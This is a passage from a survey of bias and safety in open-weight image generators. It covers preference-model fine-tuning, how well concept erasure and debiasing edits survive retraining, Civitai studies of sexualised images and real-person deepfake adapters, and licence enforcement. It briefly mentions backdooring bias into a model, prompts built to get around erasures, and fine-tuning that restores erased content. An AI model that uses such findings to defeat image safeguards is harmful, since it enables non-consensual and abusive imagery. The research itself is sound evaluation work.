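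Fine-tuning passed this preference on to image generators. Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one preference model and a small generator of celebrity faces with another, and both produced more attractive faces during training. To check demographics in the small generator, they compared 1,000 faces produced from the same seeds before and after training. The faces became younger and more female, and non-white faces often became white. The paper charts these shifts but doesn't state rates, and a generator that produces only celebrity faces may behave differently from one that produces whatever a prompt describes.

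*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports related experiments that adjusted a picture's starting noise to raise its score from a preference model, without changing the generator's weights. After adjustment with either HPS or ImageReward, a classifier labelled as white more than 80% of the pictures that had shown Black people, although the prompts didn't mention race. Adjustment with a third preference model, PickScore, raised the share of pictures flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Fine-tuning with the same preference models could push a generator's weights in similar directions, but these experiments didn't test that.

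Whether gender shifts towards men or women depends on the preference model. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' experiments, ImageReward turned more than 39% of women into men. When Mannering and colleagues adjusted the noise with version 2.1 of HPS, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 changed from female to male. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), which is mainly about video generators, found that version 2.0 of HPS strongly favoured men and version 2.1 slightly favoured women. Switching to a newer preference model could therefore reverse the direction in which fine-tuning shifts gender.

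None of these experiments started from a debiased model, but they suggest that fine-tuning for visual appeal is a harder test of a debiasing edit than fine-tuning on cartoons, because it rewards some groups' faces more than others'.

People can also train a hidden bias into a model on purpose. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost at $12 to $18.

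### Safety edits and the pictures a filter hides

He and colleagues also used Unified Concept Editing to remove unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They ran 50 prompts from a collection designed to produce inappropriate pictures and labelled one picture per prompt by hand. The software's safety filter was still on, so some pictures came out black.

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Unclear | Blocked by the filter |
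|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Edited | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Edited, then full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Edited, then DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

There were more visibly unsafe pictures after every kind of fine-tuning, and slightly more after LoRA than in the original model. Much of the rise after full fine-tuning and DoRA may be due to the filter, which blocked seven of the edited model's pictures but none after fine-tuning, perhaps because it detects nudity less well in cartoons. The total of visibly unsafe and blocked pictures fell from nine to eight after full fine-tuning and to five after DoRA, but it rose to 15 after LoRA, which is therefore the clearest case of the edit failing.

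In the same test on FLUX.1 Schnell, the filter blocked nothing. The number of unsafe pictures fell from 11 to 3 with the edit and rose to 7 after fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning partly undid the edit's effect, though a difference of four pictures could be due to chance.

### SPQR: eleven erasure methods compared

Alam and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with SPQR, a benchmark that measures safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness. They used 11 methods to remove unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned each resulting model on harmless data, and gave it prompts likely to produce harmful pictures. They used two classifiers together to identify unsafe pictures. On 250 pictures that three people had also labelled, the classifiers wrongly flagged about 10% of safe pictures and missed about 11% of unsafe ones.

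The experiments used three fine-tuning methods: LoRA, updating only the cross-attention layers, and updating the whole denoiser. The general training set had about 5,000 everyday photographs with English captions. Other sets had captions in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi, or consisted of artwork or medical scans.

The robustness score is

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta_h}}$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the model's harmfulness after fine-tuning minus its harmfulness before. If nothing changes, $R$ is 0.5, so a higher score should mean that fine-tuning made the model safer. The published scores don't fit this formula. Before fine-tuning, a method called SalUn had a harmfulness of only 0.2 on a scale of 100, so its robustness could not exceed 0.55 even if every unsafe picture disappeared. The paper gives it 1.000 after LoRA. The scores may still rank the methods correctly, but they don't reveal how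 many more unsafe pictures a model produced.

The table shows seven of the 11 methods.

| Erasure method | Full, everyday photos | LoRA, everyday photos | Full, other languages | Full, art and medical scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.942 | 0.819 | 0.571 | 0.846 |
| SalUn | 0.726 | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.872 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.950 | 0.291 | 0.652 |
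| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.923 | 0.340 | 0.826 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.292 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.149 | 0.146 | 0.259 | 0.335 |

A model's safety score before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of how well its safety held up afterward. STEREO had one of the best initial scores, 0.992, but ranked ninth in robustness after full fine-tuning on everyday photographs. RECE, which builds on Unified Concept Editing, ranked first in that test despite a lower initial score of 0.938. RECE's overall benchmark score, which combines all four measures, is 0.956 in the paper's table but 0.608 in the text. The table's figure is consistent with the scores on the individual measures.

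For most methods, fine-tuning with non-English captions damaged the edit more than fine-tuning with English ones, possibly because Stable Diffusion's text encoder learned mainly from English. Captions in Hindi or Arabic may therefore produce unfamiliar encodings that change the weights less predictably. A developer who tests an edit only with English training data could overestimate how well it will last when users fine-tune the model in other languages.

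Users who judge the fine-tuned model by ordinary pictures may not notice the loss. Picture quality improved after full fine-tuning for all 11 methods, and pictures matched their prompts as well as before or better. Some of that improvement was recovery from damage that the erasure had done.

### LoRA is gentler for some methods and harsher for others

LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning to six of the 11 methods and more to four, while RECE scored the same with both. Unified Concept Editing, one of the four, scored 0.942 after full fine-tuning but 0.819 after LoRA. These results matter for open-weight models because people often customise them with adapters such as LoRA.

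Alam and colleagues attribute LoRA's gentler effect to the small range of changes an adapter can make. Their tests of adapter size support this. With Unified Concept Editing, robustness fell from 0.923 at rank 4 to 0.819 at rank 8 and 0.671 at rank 16. But the limited range of changes can't explain why a small adapter damaged that edit more than retraining the whole denoiser did. They suggest that adapters undo narrow or localised erasures more easily, yet they describe Unified Concept Editing as one of the methods that spread safety through the network.

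Newer models showed the same broad pattern. After full fine-tuning on everyday photographs, Unified Concept Editing scored between 0.85 and 0.91 for robustness on Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, while ESD scored between 0.56 and 0.68. On one collection of prompts written to defeat safeguards, robustness on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell to 0.384 for Unified Concept Editing and 0.020 for ESD.

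SPQR measures whether unsafe pictures come back after fine-tuning, but it doesn't count the women and men in ordinary pictures. Fine-tuning could affect erasure and debiasing differently, because erasure has to suppress something the model may still be able to draw, while a debiased model has to draw both women and men in the right proportions. Unified Concept Editing uses the same calculation for both tasks, so its high ranking is some indirect evidence that its debiasing edits would last better than other methods'.

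### Why erased things come back

In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested the removal of guns, nudity and Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion. After removing guns, they fine-tuned the models on four photographs of a dog. The table shows how often ordinary prompts for a gun still produced one. Custom Diffusion is a method that teaches a model a new subject by changing a small part of its weights.

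| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 8% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

Nearly all the figures are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 pictures per test, so a rise from 8% to 10% may reflect a single picture. ESD's rise to 24% is too large to dismiss as a difference of one picture. Prompts designed to get around the erasure gave less consistent results. With one set, ESD's failures rose from 20% to 51% after DreamBooth, while with another they fell from 47% to 24%.

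Li and colleagues explain the recovery in terms of attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which words and image regions influence one another. When they fine-tuned an ordinary model, the output of some heads changed little. After they fine-tuned an erased model, the output of these stable heads was closer to the original model's than the output of other heads was. If an erasure method makes its changes in the stable heads, later training may therefore bring back the old behaviour, even though the new pictures are unrelated to it.

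Their own comparison only partly supports this account. When they erased guns without protecting any heads, the rate rose from 0% to 34% after DreamBooth. When they left the 30 most stable heads unchanged during the erasure, it rose from 0% to 6%. But leaving 30 random heads (2% to 4%) or the 30 least stable heads (0% to 4%) unchanged worked about as well on ordinary prompts. Choosing the stable heads helped mainly against prompts designed to get around the erasure, and most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning. The benefit may come largely from limiting how much of the network the erasure changes.

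### Safeguards designed to survive retraining

Li and colleagues developed SHACE from this idea. It leaves the stable heads unchanged and erases the content by changing the rest of the network. ResAlign, an earlier method, accounts for later fine-tuning while removing the content, so that the removal withstands it better. Both can become less effective when users fine-tune with a method that the developer didn't plan for. After fine-tuning with two methods that weren't used to choose SHACE's stable heads, prompts for a gun succeeded 4% of the time with SHACE, and 12% and 14% of the time with ResAlign.

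SHACE also remained effective when the new subject was a person or a vase instead of a dog, with 4% of prompts succeeding in each case. It worked on three versions of Stable Diffusion, from 1.4 to 2.0, and with up to 600 steps of DreamBooth training. Those are short runs on small sets of pictures, and the results come from the method's inventors. SHACE might not do as well under SPQR's harshest setting, which retrains the whole denoiser for 10 to 20 passes through thousands of pictures.

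Neither method can stop someone from restoring erased content by training the model on it. Li and colleagues state this limit for their own method and for others that change the model's weights. The same limit would apply to demographic balance, which people could undo without meaning any harm. For example, a photographer might fine-tune the model on portraits of doctors who are mostly men.

Applying the correction again after fine-tuning is a simpler option. In a preliminary test, Alam and colleagues repeated the original erasure on three fine-tuned models and recovered 86% of the original safety level with RECE, 81% with ESD and 60% with Forget-Me-Not. Another group, He and colleagues, also recommends re-editing fine-tuned models. A developer who debiased a model with Unified Concept Editing could publish the code and the list of professions along with the weights. The person who fine-tunes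 the model would still have to know about the edit, run the code and count the people in the new pictures to check whether it worked.

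## Studies of model-sharing sites

Studies of model-sharing sites look at what people have made with open model weights and published. On Civitai, the most active site for open-weight image models, women outnumber men in posted images by about six to one, and nearly all the adapters that copy a real person's likeness are of women. By contrast, auditors found that the original checkpoints draw mostly men for many occupations.

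These studies use only files, labels and pictures that people chose to publish, and people who run a model at home don't have to publish anything.

### A hundred models from Hugging Face

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 103 models that developers and hobbyists had released between August 2022 and December 2024. They prompted each model for 100 randomly chosen objects and generated three images of each. They used a captioning program to describe every image, then compared the objects in the description with those in the prompt.

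They used three measures. The first, which they call hallucination, is

$$H_J = 1 - \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}$$

where $X$ is the set of objects in the prompt and $Y$ the set in the description. If the prompt asks for an apple and the model draws an apple on a tree, the two sets share one object out of two, so $H_J$ is 0.5. The miss rate $M_G$ is the share of images in which a classifier doesn't recognise the requested object. The distribution measure $B_D$ describes how evenly the unrequested objects are spread, and it is low when the same few extras keep appearing. The combined score is

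$$B_{\log} = -\bigl[\ln B_D + \ln(1-H_J) + \ln(1-M_G)\bigr]$$

and a higher score means more bias in this sense.

| Type of model | Average combined score | Standard deviation | Images without the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | −1.60 | 0.31 | 0.2% |
| Photorealistic | −1.59 | 0.29 | 0.04% |
| Art | −1.16 | 0.79 | 5.4% |
| Anime | −1.15 | 1.13 | 8.3% |

General-purpose models improved somewhat over the period, while art and anime models got worse. Stable Diffusion scored −1.64 in version 1.4, −1.69 in version 2.1 and −1.77 in version 3.5 Large. The improvement is less steady if Stable Diffusion XL is included, because it scored −1.45, worse than version 1.4. Vice and colleagues left it out of the general-purpose trend because they classed it as a photorealistic model. The worsening among anime models may depend on a few extreme cases, since the two highest scores,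 1.75 and 3.37, belong to anime models from 2024.

None of this measures demographic bias. The prompts were for objects, and the score doesn't compare how often a model draws women and men, so a model that drew every surgeon as a man could still get an excellent score. In their audit, Gupta and Brown found no comparable progress on gender between versions of Stable Diffusion. The score also doesn't measure sexualised depiction. One tested model, whose name advertises sexual images, scored −1.57, about average for photorealistic models.

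The score also counts an intended style as bias. Someone who downloads an anime model probably wants anime characters, and Vice and colleagues say that the high scores of such models are partly by design. Still, some of these models drew the characters they usually produce whatever the prompt requested. An early release of Illustrious, a popular base for other anime models, failed to show the requested object in 17% of images. Fine-tuning can evidently make a model add a subject that the prompt didn't request, but the study didn't record who the characters were.

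### Six women for every man

Wagner and Cetinic (2025) provide direct evidence about the people depicted in images on Civitai. For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, they collected records of 40.6 million images and 231,252 models that users had published there by the end of 2024. Only 9,948 of the models were checkpoints, and the rest were adapters.

Civitai rates each image on a five-level scale from PG, suitable for all ages, to XXX. Wagner and Cetinic ran a classifier on a sample of 40,636 images, about 0.1% of the total, to count women and men. It detected 29,073 people.

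| Month | Images posted | Rated above PG | Women per man in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 26,789 | 41% | 3.3 |
| July 2023 | 324,691 | 50% | 5.2 |
| January 2024 | 817,261 | 59% | 5.6 |
| July 2024 | 3,518,577 | 81% | 6.8 |
| December 2024 | 5,539,773 | 80% | 5.8 |

The share of images rated above PG roughly doubled in two years, from 41% to 80%. The rise was uneven. The share had reached 51% by February 2023, stayed near half until the autumn, then climbed to about 80% by June 2024 and levelled off. The number of all-ages images also grew, from about 16,000 a month to 1.1 million, but the number rated above PG grew much faster.

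An image rated above PG isn't necessarily pornographic. According to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026), Civitai's PG-13 rating covers revealing clothes, violence and light gore, and partial nudity begins at R. Wagner and Cetinic include PG-13 images in the 80%, while Ghosh and colleagues count only images rated R and above as unsafe for work.

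The measured share of explicit content also depends on the classifier. Ghosh and colleagues studied requests that Civitai users posted with example images. By Civitai's own ratings, 43% of the requests included an image rated R or higher. OpenAI's moderation service flagged an image in 31% of the requests that had images.

Wagner and Cetinic report an average of 6.24 women per man over the two years. This is the plain average of 24 monthly ratios, so the 48 people found for January 2023 count as much as the 3,564 found for December 2024. Weighting each month by the number of people gives about 6.0. Either way, about 86% of the people were women. The classifier put the women's average age at 24 and the men's at 31, with less variation among the women. The classifier recognises only two genders and may be unreliable on cartoonish figures, but errors of a few per cent couldn't produce a ratio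 this far from even.

The ratio hardly changed during 2024, so an influx of pictures of women can't explain the rise of 21 percentage points in the share of images rated above PG. In January 2024, Civitai rated 69% of the sampled images of women and 48% of those of men above PG. By December the figures were 86% and 75%, so the gap had narrowed from 21 points to 11. Part of the remaining gap may come from the rating system, which relies partly on automatic classifiers. Wagner and Cetinic cite an audit by Leu, Nakashima and Garcia that found such classifiers wrongly flag images of women as explicit more often than images of men.

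Wagner and Cetinic counted images rather than users, and what the typical user posts could differ greatly from the typical image. If 10 of a site's 100 users each posted 90 sexualised pictures and the other 90 users each posted one landscape, about 91% of the pictures would be sexualised, although 90% of the users had posted none. The count also includes only images that people chose to share.

They suggest that the site's incentives help explain the rise. Users can reward creators with a virtual currency and vote for models to feature, and an earlier study found that sexual and other mature images attract more engagement. This is plausible, but a count over time can't separate the effect of incentives from other causes. Hosted services such as DALL-E and Adobe Firefly restrict sexual images, so people who want them may have moved to Civitai as they heard of it.

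### What the most popular models draw

Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded checkpoints two separate prompts, "woman" and "man", using the same seed and settings each time (a guidance scale of 6.5 and 15 steps). In the resulting images, the women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, from which most of the ten derive, showed a weaker form of the same contrast.

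This test used one picture per prompt from each model, which is too few to estimate a rate for any of them. The ten models' results also aren't independent, because related checkpoints often produce similar compositions from the same seed, so one unlucky seed could affect several of them. The contrast across ten popular models is still striking enough to justify a proper audit, with a hundred seeds per prompt and some prompts that describe a scene.

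The tags creators give their models show a similar pattern. Of models tagged "woman", 21% were also tagged "sexy", compared with 1.3% of adapters tagged "man". Some creators probably add popular tags to get noticed, so tags are weaker evidence of what a model draws than the images it produces.

Wagner and Cetinic also list the 30 adapters with the most downloads. At least six are for sexual imagery, and three others have names and tags that describe a "cute" or doll-like female face. About ten are meant for the negative prompt, the list of things to keep out of a picture. One of these, EasyNegative, was the most popular adapter, with 594,253 downloads. Such a file holds a made-up word that stands for whatever its maker considered a bad picture, and the program pushes each new image away from it. If the maker's bad examples included more faces of one age or ethnicity, the adapter could make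 those faces rarer, though Wagner and Cetinic didn't test for this.

### Captions from an anime image board

Wagner and Cetinic also propose that bias can enter models unintentionally through automatic captioning. Training an adapter requires a caption for every picture, and most people use a program to write them. One such program, CLIP Interrogator, produces full sentences from a vocabulary of artists, media and art movements that includes no explicit sexual terms. Others are taggers trained on Danbooru, an anime image board whose users label pictures with short tags. A Danbooru tagger might caption a photograph "1girl, red dress, white background". Danbooru's vocabulary has many sexual terms and comparatively few for subjects such as nature or art history.

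Popular training tools include these taggers, so a user can apply them to any kind of picture. Some tools also store the tags in the finished adapter. The record of one adapter, trained on 108 pictures of a female character, contains the tag "1girl" 108 times, "bare shoulders" 84 times, "breasts" 62 times and "sword" 51 times.

Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded models and could identify the captioning program for about 11,000. More than 70% of these matched Danbooru's vocabulary, and 14% matched CLIP Interrogator's. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one tag from Danbooru's "sex" category, and 5.6% had tags that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. The vocabulary extends beyond anime, as 42.6% of the models of real people included tags derived from Danbooru.

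The 70% may be too high for adapters in general. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, surveyed 63,288 adapters on one large platform. Only 21% contained detailed training records, and whether an adapter had them depended mostly on which software had produced it. If the software that stores captions also comes with a Danbooru tagger, a study of stored captions will overestimate how common Danbooru tags are.

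The effect of the tags on a model's output is also unclear. If a tagger has no tag for a common trait, training links the trait to the tags that are present, such as "1girl". But a tag for nudity could have the opposite effect, because training can then link nudity to that tag and less to "1girl". Captions full of sexual tags show that the training pictures contained sexual material, or that the tagger wrongly detected it, but not that the model will sexualise a plain prompt. A direct test would be to caption the same pictures with both programs, train an adapter on each version and compare the images the adapters produce for the prompt "a woman".

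One developer's account suggests that both the pictures and the tags matter. *Illustrious* (2024), the paper on the anime model of that name, reports that Danbooru has noticeably more female characters than male ones and that models trained on it can do worse on male characters. The developers saw large discrepancies in their first version and say they solved the problem by removing "unfocused annotations" from the data. If so, cleaning up the tags helped even though Danbooru's pictures still showed more female characters.

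### What people type

Prompts show more directly what users want. For *Civiverse*, De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic (2024) collected records of 6.5 million images posted on Civitai between October 2023 and April 2024, with 6.1 million different prompts. They split the prompts at the commas and kept the about 19,000 phrases that occurred at least 500 times. A program then grouped phrases with similar meanings into topics.

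The most common phrases were requests for quality, such as "masterpiece" and "best quality", followed by "solo" and "looking viewer" (the program had dropped the word "at"). "Large breasts" was also among the 15 most frequent phrases. None of the 15 named an occupation, so audits that use prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" may be testing something that few of these users ask for. "Solo" is a tag on the image board Danbooru. Users may have learned to write in tags because models trained on tags respond to them. If so, the image board's vocabulary would have spread from the training captions to the prompts.

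People were a leading subject among the topics, especially women and anime characters. The nationalities mentioned in prompts were mostly Asian, especially Japanese and Korean. Many phrases described body parts and sexual poses. The topics show the range of phrases better than how often people used them, because the program grouped distinct phrases. A subject with hundreds of variants, such as a body part, forms a larger group than one that everyone describes with the same two words.

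The negative prompts show what users try to avoid. Most of the common phrases concern technical faults, such as "bad anatomy", "watermark" and "blurry", but users also exclude "age spots", "acne", "overweight" and "fat woman". In the usual guidance formula, the negative prompt replaces the empty prompt, so the program pushes the picture away from these traits at every step. People who paste in a ready-made list of exclusions may therefore narrow the range of ages and bodies in their pictures without thinking about it.

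De Rosa Palmini and colleagues also report that the share of images with mature ratings rose from 55% to 73% over the seven months. This doesn't independently confirm the rise in the later, larger Civitai study, because two of the researchers worked on both and the data overlap. *Civiverse* describes these images as rated above PG-13, but they were probably rated above PG, because the monthly figures almost exactly match the later study's figures for that category. The researchers warn that Civitai may attract people whom other services refuse, so its prompts may not represent those of image generator users in general.

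### Adapters that copy real people

An adapter can also reproduce a particular person's face. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", almost all of them for making realistic pictures of an identifiable person. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Wagner and Cetinic found 33,804 adapters with Civitai's "person of interest" flag, or 15% of all adapters on the site. The two counts are close, although both depend on Civitai labels.

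Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux. They left out rarely used models and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. About 2,080 copied a real person, and 96% of those copied a woman. On Civitai, models of women also received 98% of the downloads, a much stronger skew towards women than in the site's posted images, where the figure was 86%.

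| Base model | Models examined on Civitai | Models that copy a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 7,119 | 799 (11%) |
| Flux | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |

Flux had been available for only five months when the count ended. By December 2024, 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai copied a real person. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to Flux's better image quality and easy fine-tuning. But the search missed any model whose title didn't mention its base, which may exaggerate the difference from Stable Diffusion. If creators who copied people were more likely than others to put "Flux" in the title, the 44% figure would be too high.

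A small group of users uploaded many of the "Celebrity" models. The models came from 2,804 users, half of whom had uploaded only one, while one user had uploaded 975. The number of models is therefore a poor measure of how many people make them, though each model may have thousands of downloads.

Actors and musicians were the most common targets among the hundred most popular models, but not all targets were famous. Over a thousand models had tags linking the person to Instagram, and one of these people had fewer than 10,000 followers. Some creators reported using as few as 20 photographs, so somebody could make an adapter of almost anyone who posts pictures online.

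Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they don't know how people used the adapters. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and only 0.1% were tagged "nsfw". Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave creators a reason to avoid explicit tags. These figures predate the site's 2025 ban on all models of real people.

### Requests and hidden uses

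Ghosh and colleagues studied requests on Civitai, where users can offer a reward, on average about $5 or $6, for something they want made. Of 4,847 requests between October 2023 and January 2025, 62% were for a LoRA, an adapter that the buyer, or anyone else who obtains the file, can use to make any number of pictures. Overall, 48% of the requests involved adult or graphic material, and that share passed half in September 2024.

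Of the requests, 323 asked for pictures or models of a real person, and 24 of these were also adult or graphic. Women were the targets of 289 of the 323 (89%), close to the 96% among published models, so demand is also skewed towards women. A fifth of the requesters posted about half of all requests. Ghosh and colleagues classed each request by its most explicit example image, which indicates what the requester would accept. They couldn't observe what anyone later did with the result.

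Private individuals appear much less often in public collections of adapters than in actual abuse. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a 4chan board where people ask others to make sexual images of someone. Over 41 days in early 2026 they found 24,105 such images and videos, and 56% showed people who weren't celebrities. That share is approximate, because the classifier that separated celebrities from others was right only 88% of the time. But 99% of the sexual adapters of specific people that users shared there copied female celebrities. Adapters of celebrities spread because many people want them. To target an acquaintance, a user can now give an image or video model a single photograph, which leaves no adapter to publish or count. Because the board exists for such requests, its figures don't show how most people use open-weight models.

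*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes that uploaders may not disclose that an adapter can produce a real person's likeness or sexual content, and that sites rely heavily on uploaders' descriptions, tags and sample images for moderation. Counts based on the same information will miss adapters whose uploaders leave this out. The paper proposes examining the adapter itself to work out what its maker trained it to draw.

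The mix of models also differs between collections. In *ImageGem* (2025), a dataset drawn from Civitai, 41% of the adapters were for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 9% were for Flux. On the platform that Africa and colleagues surveyed, 4% were for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 69% were for Flux. The large Civitai datasets end in December 2024 or January 2025, so they contain no adapters for Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 or other models released since.

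## Licences, hosting rules and law

Developers, model-sharing sites and lawmakers have written rules for open-weight image models, but nearly all of these rules concern sexual, unlawful or infringing pictures. Some licences forbid users to discriminate, but none of the four main types compared here requires anyone to check how often a model draws women or people of colour. The EU comes closest by requiring some developers to document how they look for bias in their training data, but it exempts most models under open-source licences.

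### What the licences require

The first version of Stable Diffusion came with *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), a licence that lets anyone copy, change and distribute the model but forbids certain uses. These include any use "intended to or which has the effect of discriminating" against people because of legally protected characteristics. An employer who illustrated job adverts only with the white men the model drew by default might breach this clause unintentionally if the pictures discouraged other people from applying. Someone who posts a picture of a male doctor on a blog almost certainly doesn't breach it. The licence makes the user responsible for complying, and the developer supplies the model "as is", with no promise that its output is balanced.

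Under the same licence, users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, and the developer reserves the right to update the model electronically. A developer could use these terms to replace a biased checkpoint, but only if users choose to install the new version. The licence doesn't require users to keep the safety filter on.

Stability AI (2024) wrote a community licence for its later models that ends if the user breaks its terms. The licence incorporates a separate use policy, which the company can change. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibits using its models to facilitate discrimination or hateful content, and also bans sexually explicit content and deliberately bypassing built-in safeguards. The policy applies to people who run the weights themselves under the newer licences, but it probably doesn't bind those who use the early models under the 2022 terms,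 which are irrevocable.

Apache 2.0, the licence of the smaller FLUX.2 klein model, mentions neither discrimination nor filters. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a developer can't simply add a use policy to Apache 2.0, because it grants broad, unconditional rights and already lists every condition for redistribution. In the paper's sample of 500 models of all kinds, 61.4% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT.

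The non-commercial licence from Black Forest Labs requires users either to run filters against "unlawful or infringing content" or to review pictures for it before passing them on. Discrimination appears only in a liability clause, as one of the injuries that could follow from a "high-risk use". The model isn't designed for such uses, and anyone who chooses one does so at their own risk.

| Licence | Example | Discrimination by users | Filters | When permission ends |
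|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M | Stable Diffusion 1 | Forbidden, even if unintended | Not required | Irrevocable |
| Stability AI community licence | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Forbidden | Users must not bypass built-in ones | If the user breaks the terms |
| Apache 2.0 | FLUX.2 klein 4B | Not mentioned | Not required | Irrevocable |
| FLUX non-commercial licence | FLUX.2 klein 9B | Only in a liability clause | Filters or review required | If the user breaks the terms, or whenever the company gives notice |

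Requiring filters does little to reduce demographic skew, because a filter checks one picture at a time. Krea's community licence (2026) requires filters against "prohibited, harmful, or unlawful content" and suggests several, including the Stable Diffusion filter, which covers only sexual content. The licence also warns that pictures may contain biases and leaves that risk with the user.

Businesses that pay to run FLUX models accept much tighter control. Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025) oblige them to report how many images they generate, use any filters the company requires, and delete a model if the company tells them to. The deletion requirement is a contractual form of recall, and it is practical because the company knows who these customers are. But Black Forest Labs has no duty to supply updates and may charge for them, so customers aren't guaranteed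 a less biased version and might have to pay for one.

### Whether anyone enforces the terms

There seems to be no public record of a developer enforcing a discrimination clause against a user of an image model, although there could have been private warnings. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, May 2025) noted that courts had not yet tested clauses of this kind. It found use-restricted licences on about 12% of the licensed models on Hugging Face and described tools for tracking whether users comply as "severely lacking". Software that searches for copies of a licence can't detect what someone does with a model on their own computer.

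A developer who did find a violation might have trouble suing. Copyright law lets an owner sue for infringement when a user breaks a condition of the licence, but its other promises are enforceable only as a contract. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Lemley and Henderson (2024) argue that American copyright law probably doesn't protect model weights at all, partly because they are functional. If so, the developer would have to rely on contract law, which is harder to use against someone who got the file from a third party and never agreed to the licence.

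Winning a lawsuit over a breach of the licence might also achieve little. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a lawyer's commentary on the licence, points out that a person who misuses a model may have nothing to give except a promise to stop. Use restrictions probably influence large companies most, because they have money to lose and lawyers who read licences, though nobody seems to have measured this for bias.

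Black Forest Labs describes some enforcement in its model card for *FLUX.2 [dev]*. The company says it may approach known deployers at random to check that they have filters or manual review, and that it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models. The card does not give the number of checks or requests. The risks it names are mainly child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, so even a thorough check would not cover who appears in ordinary pictures.

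Many restrictions also disappear as people adapt models. *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the list of forbidden uses. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared 320,065 pairs of original and derived models on Hugging Face and found that the licence had changed in 15% of them. Most changes were from restrictive licences, including those of Stable Diffusion 1 and XL, towards permissive ones. The derived models' documentation was also about half as long on average, so warnings about bias could be lost too. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined models that programmers build into applications and found that permissive terms replaced restrictive clauses in 35.5% of cases.

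Both studies cover all kinds of model. They rely on the licences people declared, so some of these changes may be careless labelling, but the next user still sees a licence without the restrictions.

Hobbyists seem to take their sense of responsibility more from each other than from formal rules. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), in *Policy or Community?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who make and share image models. The interviewees generally supported rules against explicit harms but had no clear way to verify that a model was safe. Twelve of the 19 shared models on private Discord servers, and six of those shared them nowhere else, so the rules of public sites didn't apply to their models. The researchers recruited partly through Discord, which may have raised these numbers.

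Licence terms can have a large effect when they threaten a site's own business. In 2024, Civitai temporarily banned models based on Stable Diffusion 3 because of unclear terms, according to Landian News' *Stability AI Announces New License Agreement*. The dispute was about ownership and money rather than harm, as Civitai worried that a future owner of Stability AI might claim rights over pictures from fine-tuned models. Stability AI then issued the community licence and promised in its *License Update* never to ask users to delete their images as long as they followed the law and the licence.

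### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai changed its content rules mostly because of pressure from its suppliers. In December 2023 the cloud company OctoML, which generated images for the site, stopped working with it. Days earlier, the news site 404 Media had reported that people were using Civitai to make pictures that could count as child sexual abuse material, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*.

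Payment companies had more influence. In April 2025, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes. It also stopped creators from earning money from likenesses of real people and made such content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. Civitai still lost its card processor, and from 23 May users could no longer buy the site's currency for generating images or start new memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

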